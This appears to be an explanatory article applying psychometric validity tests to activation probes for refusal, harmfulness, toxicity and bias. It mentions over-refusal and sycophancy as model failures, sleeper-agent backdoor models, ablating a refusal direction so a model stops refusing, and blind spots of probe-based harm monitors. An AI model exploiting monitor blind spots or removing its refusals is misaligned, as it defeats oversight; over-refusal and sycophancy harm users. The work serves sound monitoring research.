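# Discriminant Validity of Activation Probes for Refusal, Harmfulness, Toxicity and Bias

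## What does it mean to read a concept from a model's activations, and why might two readings be the same?

An activation probe is a small classifier that turns the numbers a language model computes internally into a score for a concept. Safety researchers have built probes for refusal, harmfulness, toxicity and social bias, and they usually name each score after the concept it was meant to measure. Discriminant validity, a term from psychological testing, is evidence that two measures with different names track different things, and even a very accurate probe can lack it.

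Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a bomb, and the chatbot apologises and declines. One probe gives the request a high "harmfulness" score and another gives it a high "refusal" score. The probes may not be detecting two different properties. Chatbots refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so one internal signal could raise both scores. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) start from the same bomb request in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. Earlier work had found that refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless prompts form separate clusters inside a model. Zhao and colleagues ask whether those clusters reflect harmfulness, refusal, a mix of the two, or a single property that people call by two names.

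### How a concept becomes a score

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands of them. That list is the activation. Researchers mostly take it from the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's update as

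$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, the attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP term transforms each token's numbers on their own. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, compare the stream to a highway. Everything travels on it together, so the topic of a request, its tone and the beginnings of a reply can all sit in the same vector.

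A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight from $w$, adds up the results, and adds a constant $b$ to get a score, $s = w \cdot h + b$. To train one, a researcher runs labelled prompts through the model, saves the activations, and uses an algorithm such as logistic regression to adjust the weights until harmful prompts score high and harmless ones low.

A difference of means needs no such fitting. The researcher averages the activations of the harmful prompts, averages those of the harmless prompts, and subtracts the second average from the first. If a model's activations had only two numbers, and harmful prompts averaged (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1), the direction would be (3, 4). A new prompt with activation (7, 1) would score 7×3 + 1×4 = 25 along it. The average harmful prompt would score 32 and the average harmless one 7, so the new prompt would look harmful.

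Researchers often use AUROC to report how well a score separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful prompts score 9 and 4 and two harmless ones score 6 and 1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and doesn't show what produced that order.

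One activation can be used to rank prompts in many ways. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a method that reads a refusal score from the last token of the prompt. A second readout from the same position sorted harmful prompts into ten categories of harm with an average AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.497 when the labels were shuffled. That position therefore also holds a good deal of information about the kind of harm. The categories were already fairly separable at the model's first block (0.903), before most of the computation that might be called recognising harm.

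A direction's name can also be only a loose description of what the direction detects. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues made a direction from a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". Scores along it identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. They suggested that the triggered and untriggered activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If so, the high AUROC is weak evidence that this direction represents danger.

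Probing only reads a model's activations, while steering changes them by adding a multiple of a direction as the model runs. In the toy model, adding (3, 4) to the average harmless activation gives (4, 5), the average harmful one. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, adding a refusal direction makes a model refuse to explain how to make a cake. Ablation removes an activation's component along the direction, so (7, 1) becomes (4, −3), which scores 0. If a model stops refusing after an ablation, the direction probably played some causal role in refusal. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding much more, since such an intervention can affect several features at once.

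A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct the activation accurately while keeping most features at zero. For example, it might represent the activation from a rude question about medicine as 3.1 times an "insult" feature plus 1.8 times a "medicine" feature. A probe's label is chosen before its data are collected, whereas an SAE's features are labeled after training, when a person or another model looks at the texts that activate each feature most strongly. The label can be wrong with either method.

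### Four concepts and what they belong to

Harmfulness here is a property of a request, meaning that a full answer would help someone do damage. Refusal is something the model does in its reply. Toxicity is a property of wording, such as insults, slurs and threats, whoever writes them. Social bias is a pattern in how a model treats people from different groups, so seeing it requires a comparison.

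Moderation tools already label some of these concepts separately. In *WildGuard*, Han and colleagues (2024) trained one classifier for three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. A labelling template in *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) also has separate labels for harm in the request, harm in the reply and refusal.

Each of the four can occur without the others:

- **Harmfulness.** "Please draft a friendly email from a bank asking customers to confirm their password." The request is for a phishing message. Its wording is polite, it singles out no group, and a careless model simply writes the email.
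- **Refusal.** "How do I kill a Python process?" The question is about stopping a computer program. A jumpy model sees "kill" and declines, which researchers call over-refusal.
- **Toxicity.** "Make this politer: 'Your report is garbage and you are an idiot.'" The wording is insulting, the request is harmless, and the model helps.
- **Social bias.** "Write a reference for Anna, a software engineer." The model praises her kindness. When the user changes the name to Daniel, it praises his technical skill, and it keeps doing this across many pairs of women's and men's names.

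The first two cases occur in practice. Zhao and colleagues collected harmful instructions that models accepted and harmless ones that models refused, and found that these instructions grouped differently depending on which token's activations were used.

The line between toxicity and bias is less settled. Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, define social bias as "disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups", which fits the example of the two references. But *PBBQ* (2025), a Persian bias benchmark, counts offensive language about a group as a form of bias, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists slurs and hate speech as types of bias, alongside explicit discrimination. Under these two broader accounts, a racial slur is both toxic and biased, so a toxicity probe and a bias probe would overlap by definition. If toxicity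 refers to the wording and bias to the pattern, researchers can test whether the two probes overlap.

These definitions also limit what a single score can measure. A refusal probe that reads the last token of a prompt runs before the model has replied, so it can detect at most an inclination to refuse. A single prompt does not contain a pattern across groups, so a bias probe that reads one may respond to a stereotype in the text or to the mere mention of a group.

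### One name for two things, two names for one

Psychologists would call each of these concepts a construct, meaning the property to be measured rather than the resulting score. Some constructs, such as personality, can't be observed directly, so psychologists ask for two kinds of evidence about whether a measure fits its name. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct. For example, two harmfulness probes built from different sets of prompts should rank new requests roughly the same way. Discriminant validity concerns measures of different constructs, and it is easy to state too strongly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe the two together as whether results correlate "with, and only with, tests for similar phenomena".

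Scores from harmfulness and refusal probes should correlate, because a well-trained model refuses harmful requests. Requiring them to be uncorrelated would therefore reject even accurate probes. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a more usable criterion, under which measures of correlated constructs may correlate, but a score should not depend on the other construct once the target is held fixed. For example, readings from a bathroom scale correlate with height because tall people weigh more on average, but a scale that showed a higher figure for the taller of two people of equal weight would be faulty. Psychologists often set out the correlations among such measures in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

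Without such checks, researchers can misname what they measure in two ways. The jingle fallacy is using one name for two things, and the jangle fallacy is using two names for one thing. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces jingle to Edward Thorndike in 1904 and jangle to Truman Kelley in 1927, who used "intelligence" and "achievement" as his example. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) gives examples from personality questionnaires. In its example of jingle, "I do unexpected things" and "I can never find anything" both appear under the label "orderliness", though the first seems to be about spontaneity and the second about mess. In its example of jangle, "I finish whatever I begin" appears under both "grit" and "conscientiousness".

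The usual refusal and harmfulness directions may also be two names for the same thing. *HARC* (2026) describes both as differences between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and researchers have used the same dataset for both. They differ only in position. The harmfulness direction comes from the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction comes from a later token, in the fixed text that closes the user's turn. Neither direction uses labels for refusal. This does not prove jangle, since a model may well compute different things at the two positions, but the different names are not evidence that it does.

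The jingle fallacy can arise here too. Barez and colleagues define a refusal vector by a different contrast, between prompts that elicit refusal and matched prompts that the model should answer. The two methods could use identical data on a model that refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one, but on a model that makes mistakes they could produce different vectors, both called "refusal".

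*Beyond redundancy* argues that psychologists' debates about surplus constructs focus more on jangle than on jingle, partly because standard tools such as factor analysis and tests of discriminant validity can detect redundancy. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) coded 17 papers from 2020 to 2025 in which computer scientists measured social concepts from text embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text). One gave rigorous evidence of convergent validity and none gave rigorous evidence of discriminant validity, although 11 made a partial attempt. The paper concludes that two studies could both report "bias" but measure different mixtures of things. It calls this jangle, but in Thorndike's and Kelley's terms it is jingle. Seventeen papers is a small sample from a neighbouring field, so the count is weak evidence of how often activation probes have the same gap.

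### What an alarm means

Teams that use probes as monitors have a practical stake in this. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, write a harm monitor's score as a mixture:

$$s = aJ + bP + \varepsilon.$$

Here $J$ is a judgment of the request, $P$ rises with the model's probability of refusing it, $a$ and $b$ are their weights, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Detection accuracy on ordinary data does not reveal the weights, because well-aligned models refuse most harmful requests, so either component would score well. If $a$ dominates, an alarm means something about the request looks dangerous. If $b$ dominates, it means roughly that the model was already likely to refuse. The monitor will then flag harmless requests that the model over-refuses and cannot catch harmful requests that the model shows no tendency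 to refuse, which are the ones where a team most needs a separate check.

How much a second alarm adds depends on whether the two probes read the same signal. Suppose 1 request in 100 is harmful, and each probe flags 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. After one alarm, the chance that the request is harmful is about 8%. If the probes make their mistakes independently, a second alarm raises it to 45%. If both read the same signal, the second probe always flags what the first does, so the chance stays at about 8%. Most real pairs presumably fall between these two cases, but a pair with identical AUROCs could match either one.

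## How do psychologists test whether two measures differ?

Psychologists mostly use correlations to test whether two measures differ. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. At 1, two scores rise and fall together in a perfect straight-line relationship, and at 0, they have no straight-line relationship. In the 1950s, psychologists worked out how to use a set of correlations to infer what a test measures.

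### What a score should and shouldn't predict

Psychologists can't check an anxiety test against a single behaviour, the way an employer who uses a block puzzle to choose workers can later check whether the high scorers did the job well, because no single behaviour is anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how to evaluate such tests. The tester predicts what the construct, in this case anxiety, should and shouldn't be related to, then checks whether the scores match those predictions.

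Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt a student's thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims. These near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they are evidence that X doesn't measure ambition.

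Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relations a nomological network, and they hold that a construct gets its meaning from its place in it. A failed prediction alone doesn't show whether the test is bad, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was poor.

They also doubted that one number could usually express a test's validity, though correlations can set limits on it. Suppose someone defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Squaring 0.40 gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle requiring creativity, the same calculation gives a tentative lower limit of 36% for the share related to creativity. That share would then lie between 36% and 84%.

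### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) organized expected and unexpected correlations into a table. They point out that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. Two questionnaires may correlate because their traits are related, or because some people tick "agree" whatever the question. A researcher with only one method can't tell which explanation is right.

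One of their examples comes from a study that measured 57 people's attitudes to their fathers and their bosses, both in interviews and with a checklist of descriptive traits. In the interviews, the two attitudes correlated 0.64. But attitude to the boss in the interview correlated −0.10 with attitude to the boss on the checklist. Since the two methods gave such different results for the same attitude, the 0.64 is weak evidence of a general attitude to authority.

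The smallest possible matrix has two traits and two methods. This one, from data by H. S. Conrad, covers knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, each tested with verbal and with pictorial items:

| | Mechanical, verbal | Electrical, verbal | Mechanical, pictorial | Electrical, pictorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, verbal | (0.89) | | | |
| Electrical, verbal | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
| Mechanical, pictorial | 0.61 | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
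| Electrical, pictorial | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 | (0.67) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well a measure agrees with itself, for instance across two halves of the same test. The pairs that share a trait but not a method (0.61 and 0.51) form what Campbell and Fiske call the validity diagonal. The pairs that share a method but not a trait are 0.63 and 0.64, and the pairs that share neither are 0.49 and 0.45. Campbell and Fiske compare these groups in four steps:

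1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero. Both do here, at 0.61 and 0.51. This is the evidence of convergent validity, and the remaining steps concern discriminant validity.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between measures that share neither trait nor method. Mechanical knowledge passes comfortably (0.61 against 0.49 and 0.45). Electrical knowledge only just passes, at 0.51.
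3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured the same way. Neither is, since 0.61 and 0.51 both fall below 0.63 and 0.64.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods the researcher uses. This step needs at least three traits, because two traits have only one correlation between them and so no pattern.

In Conrad's data, two scores agree more when they share an item format than when they share a subject. Campbell and Fiske found similar results in most of the matrices they collected. In one animal study, hunger and thirst scores from an activity wheel correlated 0.87, about as highly as each score correlated with itself on a retest. Campbell and Fiske call a 1936 study of a social intelligence test the classic failure. On average, three of the test's subtests correlated 0.28 with one another and 0.33 with differently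 built subtests of ordinary mental alertness, so the data gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability.

The methods should differ as much as possible because similar methods can agree for the wrong reason. Two near-identical questionnaires would correlate even if both measured only a habit of ticking "agree". Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a single scale, which runs from agreement between very similar methods (reliability) to agreement between very different ones (validity). Any overlap between the methods raises all the correlations across them, including those on the validity diagonal. The size of the diagonal values then shows little, and only their margin over the neighbouring values is informative.

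In Conrad's data, by one estimate, a general factor common to all four measures accounted for 61% of the systematic variation, item format for a little over 21%, and subject (mechanics or electricity) for a little over 11%. The general factor might be practical experience that teaches people both subjects, or it might be skill at multiple-choice tests, since both formats were multiple choice. Only a method less like these two, such as watching people repair things, could help separate the explanations.

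What counts as method also depends on the researcher's purpose. A tendency to agree with everything is a source of error in an anxiety questionnaire, but it is the trait of interest in a study of how readily people accept suggestions. Discrimination is harder to establish than convergence. Campbell and Fiske accept agreement between two clearly distinct methods as enough evidence of convergence, but showing that a measure of trait A differs from particular measures of B and C leaves open whether it differs from D.

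### Correcting for unreliability

Random error in two scores lowers the correlation between them, so two noisy measures of one construct can look like measures of two. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{r_{XX}\, r_{YY}}}.$$

If two questionnaires correlate at 0.60 and their reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.75, the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.75) = 0.77, so the constructs probably correlate more strongly than the questionnaire scores do.

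The correction also helps with Conrad's matrix. The correlation between the two electrical measures rises from 0.51 to 0.74, while the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method rise only to 0.63 and 0.59. Unreliable tests are therefore the main reason electrical knowledge passed the second step only narrowly. But the same-method correlations also rise, to 0.79 and 0.86, and stay above the validity diagonal, so unreliability doesn't explain the effect of item format.

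Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, explain that the formula assumes the errors in one score are unrelated to the construct and to the errors in the other score. Suppose some people fill in both questionnaires while in a bad mood. Their mood makes the answers within each questionnaire more consistent, which raises the estimated reliability, and it also raises the correlation between the two totals. The formula can't remove this shared error. The corrected value can even come out above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation.

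### Tests that need only one method

Most researchers use only one method. They give people a questionnaire with several items per construct and look for evidence that the constructs differ by examining the correlations among the items. Many use a rule that Fornell and Larcker proposed in 1981. The rule represents each construct as a factor, which is an estimated common cause of the construct's items. An item's loading is the strength of its link to the factor, and the squared loading is the share of the item's variation that the factor explains. The average of these shares across a factor's items is the average variance extracted, or AVE. Two constructs pass if both AVEs are larger than the squared correlation between their factors.

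Rönkkö and Cho show that comparing the average variance extracted (AVE) with the squared factor correlation can mislead. In one of their cases, every item has a loading of 0.72, so both factors have an AVE of 0.52. The factors correlate at 0.75, and the pair fails because the square of that, 0.56, exceeds the AVE. In another case, the loadings are 0.92 and the AVEs are 0.85. Those factors correlate at 0.91, which squares to 0.83, so the pair passes, although its constructs are much harder to tell apart. This happens because noisy items lower the AVE, while the factor correlation is already corrected for noise.

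In *A New Criterion for Assessing Discriminant Validity in Variance-Based Structural Equation Modeling*, Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt (2015) criticized the rule for the opposite reason, that it misses real problems. They simulated 10,000 datasets in which all the items measured one construct, then divided the items as if they measured two. With partial least squares, a popular estimation method, the rule detected the problem only about 15% of the time. Both criticisms can be true because partial least squares overestimates loadings, which inflates the AVE and lets pairs pass that should fail. When loadings are estimated properly, the rule rejects many pairs that most researchers would accept.

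Henseler and colleagues proposed the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, as a replacement. It compares the average correlation between items of different constructs with the average correlations among items of the same construct:

$$\mathrm{HTMT} = \frac{\bar r_{XY}}{\sqrt{\bar r_{XX}\,\bar r_{YY}}}.$$

Suppose the items for one construct have an average correlation of 0.70 with each other, the items for another average 0.64, and the correlations between the two sets average 0.60. The ratio is 0.60 / √(0.70 × 0.64) ≈ 0.896. Researchers use cutoffs of both 0.85 and 0.90, so this pair would fail the first and narrowly pass the second. In a survey of more than 10,000 customers, Henseler and colleagues found a ratio of 0.95 between satisfaction and perceived quality, although the pair had passed under the Fornell-Larcker rule.

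Rönkkö and Cho prove that the formula is the correction for unreliability, calculated with a particular old estimate of reliability. They think its name misleads people into thinking it derives from Campbell and Fiske's matrix. The objection seems fair, because the items all come from one questionnaire and a method effect they all share can be mistaken for similarity between the constructs.

Their other objection is that HTMT assumes all items measure their construct about equally well. If two constructs truly correlate 0.70 and each has items with loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, HTMT overestimates the correlation. The correlation between two items of one construct is the product of their loadings, so those correlations average 0.33. Correlations between items of different constructs average 0.25, and the ratio is 0.76. Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021), in *HTMT2*, responded by replacing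 ordinary averages with geometric means, which multiply the correlations together and take a root. In this example, the new ratio is exactly 0.70. HTMT2 works only when all the correlations are positive, and it does not correct for correlation caused by a method that all the items share.

### Factor models with traits and methods

Confirmatory factor analysis deals with methods more directly. The researcher decides in advance which factors influence which scores, and software estimates the loadings and factor correlations that best reproduce the data. For a multitrait-multimethod matrix, the score for trait $t$ by method $m$ becomes

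$$x_{tm} = \lambda_{tm} T_t + \gamma_{tm} M_m + \varepsilon_{tm},$$

where $T_t$ is the trait factor, $M_m$ is the method factor, $\lambda_{tm}$ and $\gamma_{tm}$ are their loadings, and $\varepsilon_{tm}$ is what remains. In Conrad's case, a verbal mechanics score would reflect mechanical knowledge, skill with verbal items and error. The correlation between the two trait factors then estimates how closely mechanical and electrical knowledge go together once item format is out of the way.

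Such a model needs more measures than Conrad had. Four measures give only six correlations, too few to estimate eight loadings and a correlation between traits without further assumptions. Measuring three traits with three methods each gives 36 correlations from which to estimate 18 loadings and at most six correlations among factors.

The model must also specify correctly which constructs influence which items. Rönkkö and Cho simulated constructs with a true correlation of 0.70 and let some items of one construct partly reflect the other. The average estimated correlation was as high as 0.89 when the model left out this overlap, but 0.69 when the model included it. Marsh and colleagues (2026) combine the two traditions by applying an extended version of Campbell and Fiske's framework to correlations between estimated factors.

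### How high is too high?

Rönkkö and Cho reviewed articles from three journals of organisational research and found that people use "discriminant validity" in at least two senses. Some mean that a measure reflects only its own construct, while others mean that two constructs are empirically distinguishable. Rönkkö and Cho say that two measures have discriminant validity if their correlation, after correcting for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct constructs.

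The difference matters for Klein's criterion. The faulty bathroom scale, which reads too high for tall people, might correlate only 0.6 with a tape measure and still pass any of the usual cutoffs. A low correlation between two scores therefore doesn't rule out this kind of contamination, which Rönkkö and Cho treat as a separate question.

Researchers also disagree on the cutoff. One team accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct at a corrected correlation of 0.83, while another criticised grit and conscientiousness as redundant at 0.84. Rönkkö and Cho suggest replacing the single cutoff with grades based on the upper end of the correlation's 95% confidence interval. A value below 0.80 gives no evidence of a problem, 0.80 to 0.90 indicates a marginal problem, 0.90 to 1 a moderate one, and 1 or above a severe one.

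They warn against applying even these grades mechanically. Biological sex and gender identity may correlate above 0.99 in a population, even though they are different things with different causes. But two thermometers would correlate at only about 0.45 if one worked only above freezing, the other worked only below it, and each showed zero when out of range, even though both measure temperature.

Henseler and colleagues would let the researcher choose the cutoff to suit the constructs. They consider a lenient cutoff reasonable for constructs that differ but are hard to separate in data, such as intending to use a technology and actually using it. That is sensible if there is independent evidence that the constructs differ. Without it, the researcher chooses how strict the test is based on the belief being tested.

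### Must the construct cause the score?

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Validity under this definition doesn't depend on correlations. Both thermometers are valid for temperature within their ranges, whatever the correlation between them. A tape measure is not a valid measure of weight, however closely height and weight correlate, because a change in weight doesn't change the reading.

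Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh distinguish what validity means from how to find out whether a test has it, and their account covers only the first. Campbell and Fiske's matrix can therefore still supply evidence for a causal claim. Rönkkö and Cho think Campbell and Fiske already assumed that constructs were real sources of variation in scores. Experiments that change the attribute would be better evidence, and researchers can attempt something like them on a model's activations.

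A harder objection is that the attribute being measured may not exist. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that nobody has shown that a language model has "reasoning" as an internal attribute, rather than behaving in ways that resemble it. Researchers have mostly found internal mechanisms for narrow things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network, which doesn't require assuming that the attribute exists. Borsboom objects to that approach because few psychological terms, if any, have a network rich enough to pin down one meaning. Freiesleben answers that this may be a practical limit of research on people, since a language model can take far more tests than a person can.

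Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* defines validity more broadly, to include what a score means, how people use it and what social consequences follow. Michael Kane later refined this into the view that validation is an argument from a score to its interpretation and use. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A reading test might justify giving a child extra lessons without justifying the dismissal of the child's teacher.

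Critics, including Borsboom, reply that validity then covers so much that it is hard to say where anyone establishes it. Freiesleben adds that an argument about use does little to clarify what the construct is, and notes that Kane himself thought theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network. Still, how scores are used affects how strict a test of discriminant validity should be. A corrected correlation of 0.85 between two scores may do little harm in a survey that reports both averages, but it is a bigger problem if someone treats the scores as two independent reasons for the same decision.

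### Benchmarks for language models

Some researchers now apply these ideas to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare language models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted factor models to scores from a public leaderboard and found one dominant factor, which appeared to reflect mainly the size of the language models. Larger language models do better at almost everything, so two benchmarks can correlate highly across models of different sizes even if they test different abilities. The general factor in Conrad's data was ambiguous in much the same way.

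In Kearns's alternative model, size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with some measurement error. It fitted the leaderboard data better than the ordinary factor model in a comparison that accounted for complexity. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than models based only on scaling laws, which predict performance from size. This is reasonable evidence for treating size and capability as separate, though better prediction doesn't prove that the estimated capabilities are correctly named.

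Freiesleben proposes drawing up the nomological network before writing the benchmark. For reasoning, the network could start from a well-supported theory of human abilities that places narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. The theory predicts how reasoning scores should relate to scores for memory or processing speed, so a reasoning benchmark could fail specific predictions. Freiesleben accepts that the human theory may not carry over, and that reasoning may be related to different abilities in a language model than in people.

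## How can these tests be applied to activations?

Campbell and Fiske's matrix requires a group of people, several traits, and several ways of measuring each trait. For activation probes, prompts can replace people, and concepts such as refusal can replace traits. A researcher might run 1,000 prompts through one model, score each prompt for each concept with each method, and correlate the resulting sets of scores across prompts.

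| In psychology | For activation probes |
|---|---|
| A person | A prompt, or a prompt with the model's reply |
| A trait, such as anxiety | A concept, such as harmfulness |
| A method, such as an interview | A probe, an SAE feature, a text classifier, human ratings, or the effect of steering |
| Reliability, such as a retest | Agreement between two probes trained on separate halves of the data |

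Each row has to include everything the concepts describe. Harmfulness is a property of a request and refusal is a property of a reply, so a matrix with both needs each prompt together with the model's reply. Social bias fits less well because it is a pattern across groups. Its natural row is a pair of prompts that differ only in the group, like the requests for references for Anna and Daniel. A researcher could score bias as the difference within each pair and average the other scores over the pair.

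Probes, text classifiers and human raters can give every prompt a graded score. An SAE feature is zero on most prompts, which limits how strongly it can correlate with other measures. Suppose harmfulness follows a bell curve and an on/off feature is on for exactly the most harmful 5% of prompts. Even this feature would correlate with harmfulness at only about 0.47. A low correlation for a sparse feature is therefore weak evidence that it measures something else.

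Steering is harder to turn into a column of scores. A researcher can ablate a direction and record how far the model's probability of refusing each prompt falls. But that probability can't fall much on prompts the model was already unlikely to refuse, so the scores will partly reflect the model's original tendency to refuse, whichever direction the researcher ablates.

The result also depends on how the researcher measures the effect. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief. They measured the effect with the model's own judgment of whether a steered transcript was sycophantic, and with a second model's rating, from 1 to 10, of replies written under steering. On maths questions, steering with a difference-of-means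 direction at one strength moved the model's judgment away from "sycophantic" but raised the rating of its replies from about 1 to 9.4. The replies also became much less coherent, so the higher rating may not reflect sycophancy alone. Still, a matrix should treat the two measures as separate methods.

### Methods that are too alike

Campbell and Fiske wanted methods to differ as much as possible, but many activation probes differ very little. Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes for each of three behaviours, varying how they found the direction and how they combined the tokens. They trained all five deception probes on the same pairs of prompts. On held-out pairs of the same kind, the probes' AUROCs were between 0.948 and 1.000. On role-playing scenarios, where the lie was in the answer itself and not only in the instructions, all five fell to between 0.554 and 0.706. Agreement among these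 five probes would be closer to reliability than to convergent validity.

Probes at neighbouring layers are also too alike to serve as separate methods, since the residual stream carries most of its contents from one layer to the next. An SAE feature that a researcher picked because it correlates with a probe will agree with that probe because of how it was selected. A better pair of methods would be a linear probe and human ratings, or a probe and a text classifier trained on different data with labels from different people.

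Scores from language models need particular care. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' self-reports with ratings of their behaviour by humans and by other language models. For "responsiveness", roughly how far a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-reports correlated 0.53 with the models' ratings but only 0.18 with the humans' ratings. Language models may therefore judge behaviour by shared standards that differ from people's. The evidence is weak, because the study covered only 25 models and the difference between the two correlations was barely significant (p = 0.04). But the same problem could affect a safety matrix in which one model labels the SAE features, another labels the classifier's training data, and a third judges the effects of steering.

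Two methods can agree closely because both are correct or because both make the same mistakes. *EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used five language-model judging procedures to assess whether depression interviews contained enough evidence about each symptom. It summarised their overlap with a number that would be 5 if the procedures were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. The procedures scored 1.40, close to the 1.38 that the paper calculated for five judges who each made independent mistakes 5% of the time. A score this low could therefore come from shared mistakes or from judges that are usually correct, and telling the two apart requires an outside check, such as human labels.

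### Why the raw correlation misleads

Suppose half of 1,000 prompts are harmful, the model refuses half of the prompts, and the two labels agree on 90% of them:

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 450 | 50 |
| Harmless | 50 | 450 |

Two perfect probes, each scoring 1 when its concept is present and 0 otherwise, would correlate at 0.8 here because the labels agree on 90% of prompts. When both labels are balanced, as they are here, the correlation is the share of prompts on which the labels agree minus the share on which they disagree, or 0.9 − 0.1. The probes would be just as accurate but would correlate at 0.96 if the labels agreed on 98% of prompts, and at 0 if each of the four combinations of labels had 250 prompts.

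Two harmfulness probes, one of them wrongly named "refusal", could also correlate at 0.8 if random error made up a fifth of the variance in each score. The 900 prompts on the main diagonal do little to distinguish this pair from the perfect pair, because harm and refusal go together there. The 100 off-diagonal prompts are more useful, because a real refusal probe scores the harmless prompts that the model refused high and the harmful prompts that it answered low, while a misnamed harmfulness probe does the opposite.

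The researcher can then correlate the two scores within each cell. Both labels are constant there, so neither can produce a correlation. If the probes still correlate at 0.7 among the 450 harmful, refused prompts, they share something that the labels don't capture. It might be the severity of the harm, the length of the prompt, or a single signal that both probes detect. But a within-cell correlation near zero doesn't show that the probes measure different things. Two noisy copies of the harm label with independent errors would also be uncorrelated within cells, and only their average scores in the off-diagonal cells would reveal that both track harm.

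A positive within-cell correlation can also arise when each probe measures only its own construct. A model may refuse severe requests more firmly than mild ones, so harmfulness and the inclination to refuse rise together within the cell. Yes-or-no labels hold fixed whether a request is harmful, but not how harmful it is. Klein's criterion is that a score shouldn't depend on the other construct once the target construct is held fixed. To apply it, the researcher would need graded ratings of both constructs.

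Sorting prompts by what the model did can also create correlations. For example, a model might refuse when a request's severity and alarming wording together pass some threshold. Refused prompts with mild wording would then have to be fairly severe, and those with low severity would have to be alarmingly worded. Severity and wording would tend to be negatively correlated among the refused prompts even if they were unrelated across all prompts. A negative correlation between a harmfulness probe and a toxicity probe among refused prompts would therefore be poor evidence that the model separates the two concepts.

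All of these tests are less precise when cells contain few prompts. With 50 prompts, the estimated correlation will often fall anywhere between about −0.28 and 0.28 even if the true correlation is zero. In a random sample of a well-aligned model's traffic, each off-diagonal cell would contain far fewer than 5% of the prompts, so a team has to look for such prompts deliberately, as Zhao and colleagues did.

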